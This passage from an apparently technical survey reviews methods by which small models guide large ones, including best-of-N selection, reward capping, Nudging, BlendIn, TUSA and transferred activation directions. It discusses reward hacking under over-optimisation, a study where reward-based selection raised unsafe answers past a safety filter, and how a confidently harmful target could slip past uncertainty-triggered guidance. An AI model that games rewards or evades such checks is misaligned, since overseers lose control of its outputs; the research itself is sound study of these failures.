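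They then looked for the effect with real reward models. A target model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt, and reward models with 44 million parameters scored them. A well-established reward model served as a proxy for true quality and supplied the preferences used to train the small ones. In some runs where a quarter of those preferences were noisy, true quality rose and then fell as N increased, while the small model's score kept rising.

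Their remedy, *soft best-of-N* selection, relies on the score less heavily by drawing one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it ignores the score, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the λ beyond which true quality stops improving, and it can choose N in the same way. In a simulation where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

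HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers. Developers can often get these from people or from a more expensive reward model. They may not be able to get them when the target model is more capable than anyone available to check its answers, which is also when a small guide would be most useful.

Even with a safety filter, choosing by reward among more samples can make an unsafe answer more likely. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) ran a 7B target on harmful requests, removed the answers that an 8B filter flagged, and chose among the rest by reward. With one reward model, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. Both reward models chose from the same filtered answers, so the difference came from how they ranked the unsafe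 answers that the filter had missed.

### Capping the reward

Methods that steer while the answer is being generated can over-optimise too. Wang and colleagues report reward hacking in such methods and say that capping the reward reduced it. The best model under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the original model's probabilities by exp(reward/β), up to normalisation, so if every reward lies between 0 and B, no answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as probable. With B = 3 and β = 1, the limit is about 20. The cap restrains the guide in the same way as limiting the number of samples.

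Simply capping rewards at B prevents the guide from distinguishing good answers from excellent ones. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the cap left ARGS's score almost unchanged (3.29, compared with 3.26 without it) but lowered controlled decoding's from 3.10 to 2.96.

Wang and colleagues instead asked which reward within the bounds would serve the user best. Suppose a target gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. Steering with those values and β = 1 produces the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps the system close to the target's original output distribution. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that to 69%. They prove that the best reward is always zero for answers below a quality threshold and the maximum for answers above it. The threshold varies by prompt, and the software estimates it from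 a sample of the target's answers.

The experiments used a smooth curve instead of a sudden jump. In the same test, this raised the average reward to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding. These scores came from the same reward model that steered the text, so GPT-4 provided a separate check. It rated answers written with the reshaped reward at least as good as those written with the original reward in about 67% of comparisons. The reward models and the target models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters each. A much smaller reward model would probably make more errors, and a cap limits how far those errors can push the target but does not correct them.

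## Deciding when the small model should intervene

Another way to limit the damage from a small model's errors is to have it intervene less often. Many interventions may be unnecessary, since proxy-tuning guides left the target's most likely token unchanged at most positions. The hard part is identifying during decoding which tokens need guidance.

### Why constant guidance can do harm

Each unnecessary intervention risks spoiling a good token. Suppose a guide spoils 1% of the tokens it acts on. If it acts on all 300 tokens of an answer, it has a 95% chance of spoiling at least one, and the target must then continue from the mistake. If it acts on only 30, the chance is 26%.

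A poor guide can do a lot of damage when it steers every token. Hu and colleagues used ARGS, whose reward model is trained on complete answers, to steer every token from a 1.7B Qwen3 base model. On everyday requests, the average score from a separate reward model fell from 1.81 to −9.57. A guide trained to score unfinished text also acted on every token, but it raised the average to 5.53. So constant guidance can work, but only if the guide's scores are useful at most positions.

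*Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MARA, whose guide is a three-layer network with 4 million parameters. At each step, the software lists the larger target model's most likely next tokens in order of probability. The guide reads the target's hidden activations and accepts or rejects the tokens one at a time, and the first one it accepts goes into the text. If it rejects every token before the last, the software uses the last, which is the least likely on the list.

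Zhang and colleagues tested MARA on seven instruction-tuned targets with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report a *preference rate*, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. Against the unguided targets, the guided models averaged between 26% and 34% on three sets of safety-related prompts. Guidance sometimes made responses safer but less helpful. With Mistral 7B v0.3 on one set, the rate was +65% for harmlessness and −43% for helpfulness. In a test with a 1B target, 66% to 74% of the tokens the guide accepted were the target's first choice, so the guide left most tokens unchanged.

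Zhu and colleagues later found that MARA's guide assigns nearly equal probabilities to accepting and rejecting most tokens. MARA ignores the size of the guide's preference, so a 52% probability of rejection has the same effect as a 99% probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that such weak preferences add noise. But these preferences may still carry some information, because MARA's training includes a bonus for varied decisions, which pushes the probabilities towards an even split.

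### Nudging: a word from the guide when the target is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, bring in the guide when the target, an untuned base model, is uncertain. They first had tuned models write answers and compared each token with the base model's predictions at the same position. They counted tuning as having made a clear difference where the tuned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. The base model's highest probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning had made a clear difference.

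They then checked whether a small tuned model could replace a large one at those positions. Llama 2 70B Chat's top-ranked token was among the 7B version's top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. For OLMo's 7B and 1B models, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

In Nudging, the target writes alone as long as its most likely token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. When the probability drops below that, a small tuned guide supplies the next word and the target resumes. The guide supplies whole words because the target might extend a single token into a different word. With Llama 2, the guide often began with "Sure", and the target turned it into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. The guide also determines where the answer ends. It writes up to 16 tokens ahead, and if it finishes the answer within them, the software uses that ending.

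In one problem, a girl eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B alone answered 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With the guide, it began its answer "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct total of 6.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on 11 benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and simple puzzles.

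| Target and guide | Target alone | Guide alone | Guided target | Directly tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 7B guide | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2B guide | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B, 1B guide | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

As in the proxy-tuning tests, the prompts contained no worked examples, so the gains over the guides alone (9.5 to 15.4 points) are more informative than the gains over the untuned targets. The guide supplied about 10% of the tokens on most benchmarks. For Gemma 2 it supplied about 5%, which was enough to close 93% of the gap. Larger guides added little in tests with Gemma 2, while larger targets helped considerably.

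The lead over the directly tuned Llama model depends on one odd task, a set of coin-flip puzzles. Without it, direct tuning would be ahead by 0.7 points. In these puzzles, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say which side is up at the end. The directly tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%.

Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with proxy-tuning on up to 200 questions from each benchmark. Nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher on average in all three model families. With Gemma 2, more than half of Nudging's lead came from a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, and proxy-tuning did better on all three arithmetic benchmarks. The proxy-tuning version also used only each model's 100 most likely tokens, which may have lowered its scores. Nudging's advantage in speed is clearer. An efficient implementation of Nudging with a 70B target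 and a 7B guide ran at 87% of the speed of the target alone.

A badly placed word from the guide can spoil the target's answer. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Gemma 2 27B alone produced "young" and "youthful", but with the guide it wrote "You are a helpful assistant." Nudging also did poorly with Llama 3, whose small tuned models had extra training in mathematics and reasoning. The 8B guide alone solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems, but the 70B base model with this guide solved only 68.5%. A target can be unsure about style while its guide is better at the task, and Nudging then leaves most of the writing to the model that is worse at it.

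### When more guidance goes with worse results

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested Nudging more systematically in *To Intervene or Not*, using nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. They paired each of three guides (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with each of three base targets (8 or 9 billion).

Results varied widely across pairs of guide and target models. On GSM8K, the same Llama 3.1 8B target solved 59% of problems with a Gemma guide and 27% with a Qwen guide. The Qwen guide failed with the Qwen target on every benchmark, while the Llama and Gemma guides had some success with targets from their own and other families.

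Guide-target pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score worse, particularly when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. The correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest (a set of safety prompts). Gan and colleagues attribute this to mistakes by the guide that trigger further interventions. For example, if the guide writes "+" where the problem needs "−", the text no longer makes sense, so the target becomes less certain and the guide intervenes again.

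That is plausible, but a correlation across nine pairs can't establish it. The Qwen guide had high intervention rates and poor results in several pairs, so the correlation may partly reflect one unsuitable guide. The intervention rate is still a useful warning sign, because developers can measure it on a few prompts without knowing the right answers.

Gan and colleagues also tested whether pairs failed because the two models preferred different words. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the target's 50 most likely tokens. This overlap did not predict performance on any benchmark. With only nine pairs, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

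If too much guidance is the problem, one remedy is to limit it. Gan and colleagues tried rejecting all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%. The table shows the percentage of 100 GSM8K problems solved, along with results for BlendIn, their own method. The directly tuned targets scored 86% to 87%.

| Guide | Target | Target alone | Nudging | Nudging with cap | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
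| Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 54 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 67 | 58 | 67 |

The cap lowered every score, including that of the last pair, whose average intervention rate was already below 15%. One likely reason is that target models need the most help near the start of an answer, so the running rate can pass 15% early even if the final rate would be lower. The cap then blocks good suggestions as well as bad ones.

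### Averaging the two models' predictions

BlendIn brings in the guide at the same points as Nudging but doesn't automatically use its suggestion. It takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities and picks the token with the highest result. The guide's weight is

*g* / (*g* + *t*) + 0.1 × *s*

where *g* is the guide's highest probability, *t* is the target's highest probability, and *s* is the probability the target gives to the guide's first choice. The target gets the rest of the weight. The guide therefore counts for more when it is surer than the target, and slightly more when the target also finds its suggestion plausible.

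Suppose a problem requires subtraction and the target must generate the operator. The target's highest probability is 0.38, below the threshold of 0.4, so the software queries the guide. The table shows the results for a low-confidence guide and a high-confidence guide, both of which rank the wrong operator first.

| Next token | Target | Unsure guide | Average | Confident guide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
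| − | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| + | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The unsure guide has a weight of 0.40 / 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.53. Nudging would insert this guide's "+", but the average ranks "−" higher. The confident guide has a weight of 0.72, and its mistake goes into the text.

In the tests on 100 prompts per benchmark, BlendIn matched or beat Nudging for every pair reported. Gan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 50%, which is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100. On the full benchmarks, which were run with three pairs, no score rose by more than two points and most didn't change. The sample results are also hard to reconcile with the full results. With Nudging, the Llama guide and Gemma target scored 10% on the XSTest sample and 90% on the full set, which suggests that the scoring differed. The experiments identify a weakness in Nudging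 but provide little evidence that averaging fixes it.

### Waiting for a confident guide

TUSA, which Zhu and colleagues built on MARA, uses the guide's confidence instead of the target's. The guide either accepts or rejects, so the entropy of its decision (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. TUSA subtracts the actual entropy from this maximum, which gives zero for an even split and 0.37 when the guide is 90% sure.

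The software then multiplies this number by a measure, scaled from 0 to 1, of how rare the proposed token is in a large collection of documents. The measure is high for words such as "trafficking" and low for words such as "the". The software compares the product with a threshold, which is the average product over the previous ten tokens multiplied by a factor that is often about 0.5. If the product is at least as high as the threshold, the guide judges the token as it does in MARA. Otherwise the software keeps the target's token.

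For example, if the recent average is 0.1, the threshold might be 0.05. A guide with 90% confidence about a token with a rarity of 0.8 gets a product of 0.29 and can intervene. At 55% confidence, the product is 0.004 and it can't. But if the guide's confidence has been close to 50% for the last ten tokens, the average might be 0.006 and the threshold 0.003, so 55% confidence would be enough. TUSA therefore selects moments when the guide's confidence is higher than usual, though it may still be low. In the experiments, the guide judged between 27% and 67% of tokens, depending on the target and the benchmark.

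Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with MARA on five instruction-tuned targets of 3 to 8 billion parameters, counting an answer as the winner only if it scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. On three safety benchmarks, TUSA had the better overall preference rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, with average leads of about 7, 4 and 3 percentage points. On two benchmarks of general requests, its leads were about 5 and 6 points.

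The improvement came mainly from helpfulness, which rose in 14 of the 15 safety comparisons. Harmlessness fell in nine of them, by as much as 20 points, so skipping half of the guide's checks often made results worse for someone who mainly wants to prevent harm. The judges were also the same two 7B models that supplied the guide's training rewards, so they may miss the same problems it does. In a check with GPT-4 on one target and benchmark, the overall gain was similar and harmlessness again fell slightly.

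Which tokens were skipped mattered more than how many. On one benchmark, TUSA beat a version that skipped the same share of tokens at random by an average of 12 points, but beat constant guidance by only 4, so random skipping was probably worse than no skipping. Using the guide's confidence without the rarity measure gained at most 4.5 points over constant guidance, compared with up to 11 when both were used. Skipping saved little time because running the target model took 94% of the total time.

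### Steering at uncertain junctions

Hu and colleagues' sparse junction steering again uses the target's uncertainty to decide when to intervene, but its guide is a value model. As in controlled decoding, this model reweights the target's most likely tokens, here the top ten. It intervenes only where the entropy of the target's predictions is above a threshold, which worked best at about 1.0. For comparison, an even split between three tokens has an entropy of 1.1.

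Entropy was compared with several other triggers on target models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. One steered random tokens, one steered only the beginning of the answer, and one steered at points where the target's attention reached far back in the text. Entropy gave the best results at nearly all intervention rates. Steering only the beginning did well on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, perhaps because the first words often determine whether a model refuses, but it did worse on ordinary requests.

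With the best threshold, the small model intervened more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, because the target models were less certain how to answer the harmful ones. Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched choosing the best of eight complete answers, with about a quarter of the computation. Increasing the steering strength sometimes lowered scores when every token was steered, but selective steering worked at higher strengths.

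In the main experiments, the value model was as large as the target, so these results provide little evidence about small guides. In a smaller test, a 4B value model steered 8B and 14B Qwen3 targets, and a 3B value model steered an 8B Llama target. Steering still worked, and the best intervention rates were often lower than with value models as large as their targets.

Intervention rates are comparable only within one method, because an intervention does different things in different methods. In Nudging, it puts a weaker model's word into the text. In junction steering, it only adjusts the odds among tokens the target already favours. In TUSA, an intervention can leave the target's first choice in place. Hu and colleagues' best range of 20% to 80% therefore does not necessarily contradict Gan and colleagues' warning about rates above 20%.

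### Confident mistakes

| Method | When the guide acts | What the guide does | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Target's top probability is low | Writes the next word | Target's confident mistakes, any mistake by the guide |
| BlendIn | Target's top probability is low | Shares the choice with the target | Confident mistakes by either model |
| TUSA | Guide is surer than usual and the token is rare | Accepts or rejects the token | Guide's confident mistakes, mistakes in common words |
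| Junction steering | Target's entropy is high | Reweights the target's top tokens | Target's confident mistakes, errors in the guide's scores |

Intervening when the target is unsure takes the least extra computation, because the target computes its probabilities anyway, but it misses every mistake the target makes confidently. In Fei and colleagues' analysis, a threshold of 0.5 would miss up to a fifth of the positions where tuning made a clear difference, and Nudging normally uses a lower threshold, which misses more. If the target gives a wrong drug dose with a probability of 0.9, three of the four methods leave it in place, even if the guide would have given the right dose.

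Letting the target's own predictions determine when the trusted guide can act is a serious limitation if the target is untrusted. Hu and colleagues saw uncertainty on harmful requests, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary models. But a model trained to give harmful answers would probably give them confidently, and none of these papers tested such a target.

TUSA can in principle correct a confident target, since its trigger doesn't depend on the target's certainty. MARA can too, but its candidate list may prevent this. In Zhu and colleagues' settings, the list contains the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If one token holds more than that, it is the only candidate, and MARA has to accept it.

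A guide can also be confident when it is wrong, as in the subtraction example, and its confidence then lets the mistake through. Gan and colleagues tried a stricter filter, which accepted a suggestion only if the guide was more confident than the target and the target also ranked the suggested token highly. This filter mostly did worse than Nudging. With a Llama guide and target, the GSM8K score fell from 58% to 45%.

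Using rarity to find important tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because rarity is a poor measure of a word's importance in a particular sentence. The word "not", for example, is very common but can reverse an instruction. Zhu and colleagues argue that the guide model's high confidence can make up for a low rarity value, but their examples of low-scoring tokens include the numeral "5", which could be the most important token in a prescription.

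Fei and colleagues suggest also using information from the guide to decide where to intervene. One way would be to run the guide at every step and have it act wherever the two models strongly disagree. This would catch some of the target's confident mistakes, and it would add little computation if the guide were much smaller than the target. But the models would also disagree where the target's prediction was better, and the software could not distinguish those cases from the target's mistakes.

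## Guidance across vocabularies, model families and restricted interfaces

Comparing two models at every step works only if both choose among the same tokens. Models from different developers usually don't, and a company that sells access to its model may not reveal the model's predictions at all. Both problems limit which small models can guide which large ones.

### Why logits from different vocabularies don't add up

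Each vocabulary numbers its tokens differently. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, token 509 is "ld". In a model with another vocabulary, token 509 could be a different piece of text, so adding the two models' logits by token number would be meaningless.

Matching tokens by spelling solves only part of the problem. Suppose the target's tokenizer splits "unworkable" into "un" and "workable", while the guide's splits it into "unwork" and "able". After the target generates "un", guidance requires a score for "workable", which isn't in the guide's vocabulary. The guide's scores for other tokens are also unreliable at this point, because words beginning with "unwork" never started with a separate "un" in its training text, so it predicts some other word after "un".

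This mismatch can have a large effect even within one model. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 1B the text "Hello wor", which its tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it assigned the single token " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times as high, even though the prompt contained less of the word.

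### Re-encoding text or predicting bytes

Chunk-level search gets around the vocabulary mismatch by having the target write a longer passage, converting it to plain text, and splitting it again with the guide's tokenizer. It then scores the passage by adding up the guide's log probabilities for the resulting tokens. If the guide's tokenizer splits "unworkable" into "unwork" and "able", the word's score is the log probability of "unwork" plus that of "able" after it, however the target split the word.

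Another option is to combine only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, but this works poorly when the vocabularies differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues' ThinkLogit and Gan and colleagues' BlendIn both guided target models from other families.

Hayase and colleagues keep the guidance at every step by making all the models predict bytes. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. The software calculates the probability of each possible next byte from each model's token probabilities, without changing the models' weights.

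Suppose the text ends in "un" and the guide gives the three tokens that fit these letters probabilities of 0.12 for "unwork", 0.06 for "unclear" and 0.02 for "un", which add up to 0.20. The next byte is therefore "w" with a probability of at least 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%, and "c" with at least 30%. The remaining 10% belongs to the token "un", and the software divides it among the possible next bytes using the guide's probabilities for the first byte of the token after "un". The software does the same calculation for the target, using the target's own tokens. Both models then have a probability for each possible byte, and the proxy-tuning formula can combine them.

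The number of token sequences that spell out a given text grows exponentially with its length, but a tokenizer would produce very few of them. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces of text in a fixed order. With this encoding, checking each pair of neighbouring tokens is enough to tell whether the tokenizer could have produced a sequence, and Hayase and colleagues discard the sequences that fail. On random 100-character passages, their method processed an average of 24.24 tokens, compared with 23.51 for ordinary tokenization. An earlier exact method would have had to process about 2 × 10³⁰.

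The conversion loses little accuracy. OLMo 2 1B needed 0.85 bits per character to predict English text as tokens and 0.87 after conversion, where lower is better. Predicting characters without the correction took 6.94 bits. The main drawback is speed. English text in the test averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so a system that writes one byte at a time needs several times as many steps. The method also doesn't cover two other common kinds of tokenizer, for which the check on neighbouring pairs fails.

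### OLMo guides and a Llama target

Hayase and colleagues used the converted models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, an untuned base model from Meta, with a pair of OLMo 2 1B guides. The tuned guide, OLMo 2 1B Instruct, had learned to follow instructions and write out its reasoning. The table gives scores in percent. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Test | 8B target alone | 1B tuned guide alone | Guided target |
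|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The GSM8K result is impressive because the guided system beat both models by more than 20 points, and the target's own score was a fair measure of its arithmetic, since the prompts included five worked examples. On MMLU, the target alone did little better than guessing among the four options, probably because it had no examples to follow, but the guided target also beat the guide by 24 points. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama 2, a 70B target beat its 7B chat guide by at most 9 points.

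On AlpacaEval 2, the guided target only tied with the guide, so the larger model added nothing measurable on open-ended requests. The experiment didn't include a directly tuned version of the 8B target, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned target the guidance closed.

### What a closed model has to reveal

Methods differ in how much they need from a target that someone else controls.

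| Method | What the target must provide | Must vocabularies match? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit offset, contrastive decoding | Logits or log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, at every token | Yes, unless the software converts the models to bytes |
| Logit offset for a few fixed options | Log probabilities for those options | Only for the options |
| Nudging | Probability of the most likely token, continuation of supplied text | No |
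| Chunk-level search | Sampled text, continuation of supplied text | No |
| Best-of-N selection | Finished answers | No |
| Adding a direction to activations | Access to hidden activations | Not for the addition itself |

"Continuation of supplied text" means that a user can supply the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Without this, a guide can't change a word and let the target continue.

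When Liu and colleagues proxy-tuned GPT-3.5, they could steer only one token per question, because OpenAI's interface always began a new reply rather than continuing a partial one. The interface also returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the answer was a single letter from A to D and the rest of the vocabulary didn't matter.

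GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. The test, RealtimeQA, had 3,531 questions from news sites, dated between June 2022 and December 2023. To give the guide model more recent information, Liu and colleagues searched Google for ten articles on each question and trained Llama 2 7B further on them. They then added the resulting change in the small model's logits to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters. They skipped the 1.8% of questions for which none of the letters was among GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

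Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and its guidance raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's gain, about 80 more correct answers, was statistically significant. The guide helped even though it was 17 points less accurate than GPT-3.5. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since the guide was trained on articles retrieved for the test questions. A guide trained on the news in general would probably help less. Anyone who has the right articles can also put them in the prompt, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

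### Log probabilities on commercial interfaces

Newer closed models may not allow even this. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives code for printing the log probability of each token and its alternatives. Documentation from LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning log probabilities and now gave an error. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

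OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quotes a GPT-5 series error message saying that reasoning models don't support log probabilities. Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models through OpenAI's software, but its documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4 says that requests for log probabilities are ignored.

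The forum posts are reports from individual users and cover nothing newer than Gemini 3.6 Flash and the GPT-5 series, so it is uncertain what the newest models return. Nothing here suggests that any of these companies offers logits for the whole vocabulary, which ordinary proxy-tuning needs. For the leading closed models, the safest assumption is that outsiders can rank finished answers but can't steer individual tokens.

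Reasoning models are also hard to guide from outside because much of their text is hidden, and a guide can't score or steer reasoning it never receives. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, responses through the OpenAI SDK leave out Claude's thinking, while Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of it.

### CoSteer: a local model that personalises a cloud model

If a company did provide full logits, a small model could steer the company's large model using information the company never receives. *CoSteer* (2026) tests this for personalised writing. The user's phone or laptop holds a small model and private context, such as a profile and past messages. The large model runs in the cloud and receives only the request.

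At each step, the small model makes one prediction with the private context and one without it. The device combines them with the cloud model's log probabilities:

cloud model + *k* × (small model with context − small model without context)

It chooses a token and sends it back to the cloud, where the large model predicts the next one. Nobody has to train a guide, because the private context provides the guidance that comes from tuning in proxy-tuning.

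The paper describes the method as an optimisation that runs for up to twenty rounds at every token, with a KL penalty to keep the result close to the cloud model. Each round adds another multiple of the same difference, so the result is always a logit offset, and the rounds only determine the total multiple, *k*. With one round, *k* = β / (λ + 1/η), where β is the weight on the difference, λ is the weight of the penalty and η is the step size.

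The table gives GPT-4o's scores for how well personalised the writing was. Higher is better.

| Cloud model | Local model | Local model with context | Cloud model without context | Guided cloud model | Cloud model with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.63 | 7.63 | 8.50 | 8.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.60 | 7.87 | 8.64 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 7.52 | 7.13 | 7.73 | 8.44 |
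| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | 7.79 | 7.99 | 8.65 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 7.79 | 8.22 | 8.56 | 9.03 |

The guided system beat both the local model and the uninformed cloud model in every pair. With the 7B local model, the cloud model added only 0.04 points, so a user who can run that local model might as well use it alone. In the Llama pair, personalisation improved but the overall quality score fell from 7.69 to 7.29.

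The smallest guide, a 0.6B model, had little effect on simpler requests. When users asked for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting writing, it changed the 32B model's scores, which were mostly near 0.78, by less than 0.01. The paper suggests that the KL penalty limits steering when the capability gap is very wide, but *k* depends only on the settings, not on the gap. The settings themselves or a weak signal from the small model are more likely causes.

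Privacy is also only partial, because the cloud still receives every token of the answer. The paper proposes an optional filter on the device that removes personal details before sending.

The "cloud" models in *CoSteer*'s tests were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A real service would have to send its full set of predictions for every token and wait for the device to reply. One variant stops guidance once the cloud model has been confident for several tokens in a row, which reduces traffic and saves time but leaves the rest of the answer unguided. For models with different tokenizers, *CoSteer* uses either the tokens they share or Hayase and colleagues' byte conversion.

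### Moving a direction from a small model to a large one

People who can access a model's hidden activations can also steer it by adding a vector to them. Researchers have found that many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so a vector that points that way makes the behaviour more likely. A direction found in a small model doesn't fit a larger one, whose activations usually have more dimensions, but a linear map can translate it.

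1. Researchers run the small model on prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't. They average the activations at one layer for each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction *v*.
2. They run both models on the same text and record the activations at a similar relative depth.
3. They fit a matrix *A* and a constant *b* so that *A* × (small model's activation) + *b* comes as close as possible to the large model's activation.
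4. As the large model writes, they add a multiple of *Av* to its activations.

The constant isn't needed in the last step. Since *v* is the difference between two activations, *b* appears in both translations and cancels out.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that such a map should exist between models that share a tokenizer and training data. They tested this by translating directions from Google's Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. For the base models, they fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text. On multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, the translated directions changed the 9B model's preferences much as its own directions did, with high correlations on most tasks. The translated directions were also about as effective as the model's own at changing how often it refused requests, although that test used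 only 15 answers at each steering strength.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted an even simpler map without using any text. They needed only the vectors, one per token, that each model uses to turn its final activations into logits. They used the map to carry directions from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. The corresponding vectors in Gemma 2 were much less alike across sizes, so this method may not work for the family that Bello and colleagues used.

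A linear map from a smaller space to a larger one also can't reach every direction in the larger space. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions and those of the 9B model have 3,584, so the map misses at least 1,280 dimensions. If the larger model represents something there that the small model never learned, no translated direction can isolate it. Bello and colleagues leave open how large a size gap the method can handle, giving the example of a 100-million-parameter model steering one with 70 billion.

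### VERS: from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that differ more in size than Gemma's 2B and 9B models. Vitenko aimed to make reasoning models write less by discouraging them from repeatedly checking their work.

The direction came from a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took a single solution by Qwen3 1.7B to a competition problem and found 35 points just before an expression of doubt. At each point, the description ended with a prediction of the next words, such as "Wait". Vitenko replaced that prediction with one that the solution would continue, then rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description. The direction was the average difference between the two rebuilt activations, and the software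 added it at paragraph breaks.

Fitted maps transferred the direction to three larger models. The table compares each model with and without steering on 400 questions from the MATH test and 128 harder competition problems. The two largest models use 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Tokens saved, MATH | Change in accuracy, MATH | Tokens saved, competition | Change in accuracy, competition |
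|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The direction therefore still worked in a model with about 138 times as many parameters. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so the shortening didn't come from the maps or from disturbing the model. On the 8B and 30B models, the translated direction also shortened answers more than a direction built by a simpler method from each model's own activations. Because the methods differ, this doesn't show that translated directions are better than native ones. A direct test would need a new autoencoder for each large model.

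The accuracy results are less encouraging. The larger models solved at least 97.8% of the MATH questions without steering, so these questions were a weak test of whether steering damages reasoning. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems, perhaps because the direction suppresses useful checks along with unnecessary ones. Simply telling the source model to be concise was also a strong alternative to steering. On the full GSM8K test, the instruction saved 34.9% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy, while steering saved 45.8% and lost 0.8 points.

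Transferring the explanations was harder than transferring the direction. Vitenko mapped activations from the 8B and 30B models into the small model's space, used the autoencoder to describe them in words, and rebuilt them from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations captured 33% and 39% of the variation in the originals, compared with 63% for the small model's own activations. Mapping alone preserved 58% and 69%, so the further loss came from putting the activations into words.

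The descriptions also revealed little that was specific to the larger model. When two models were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting, the difference between their descriptions correlated only weakly with that gap (0.07 to 0.19). The small model's autoencoder mostly described the text itself, so it would be of little use for predicting what a larger model is about to do.

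### PRISM: translated directions for safer tool use

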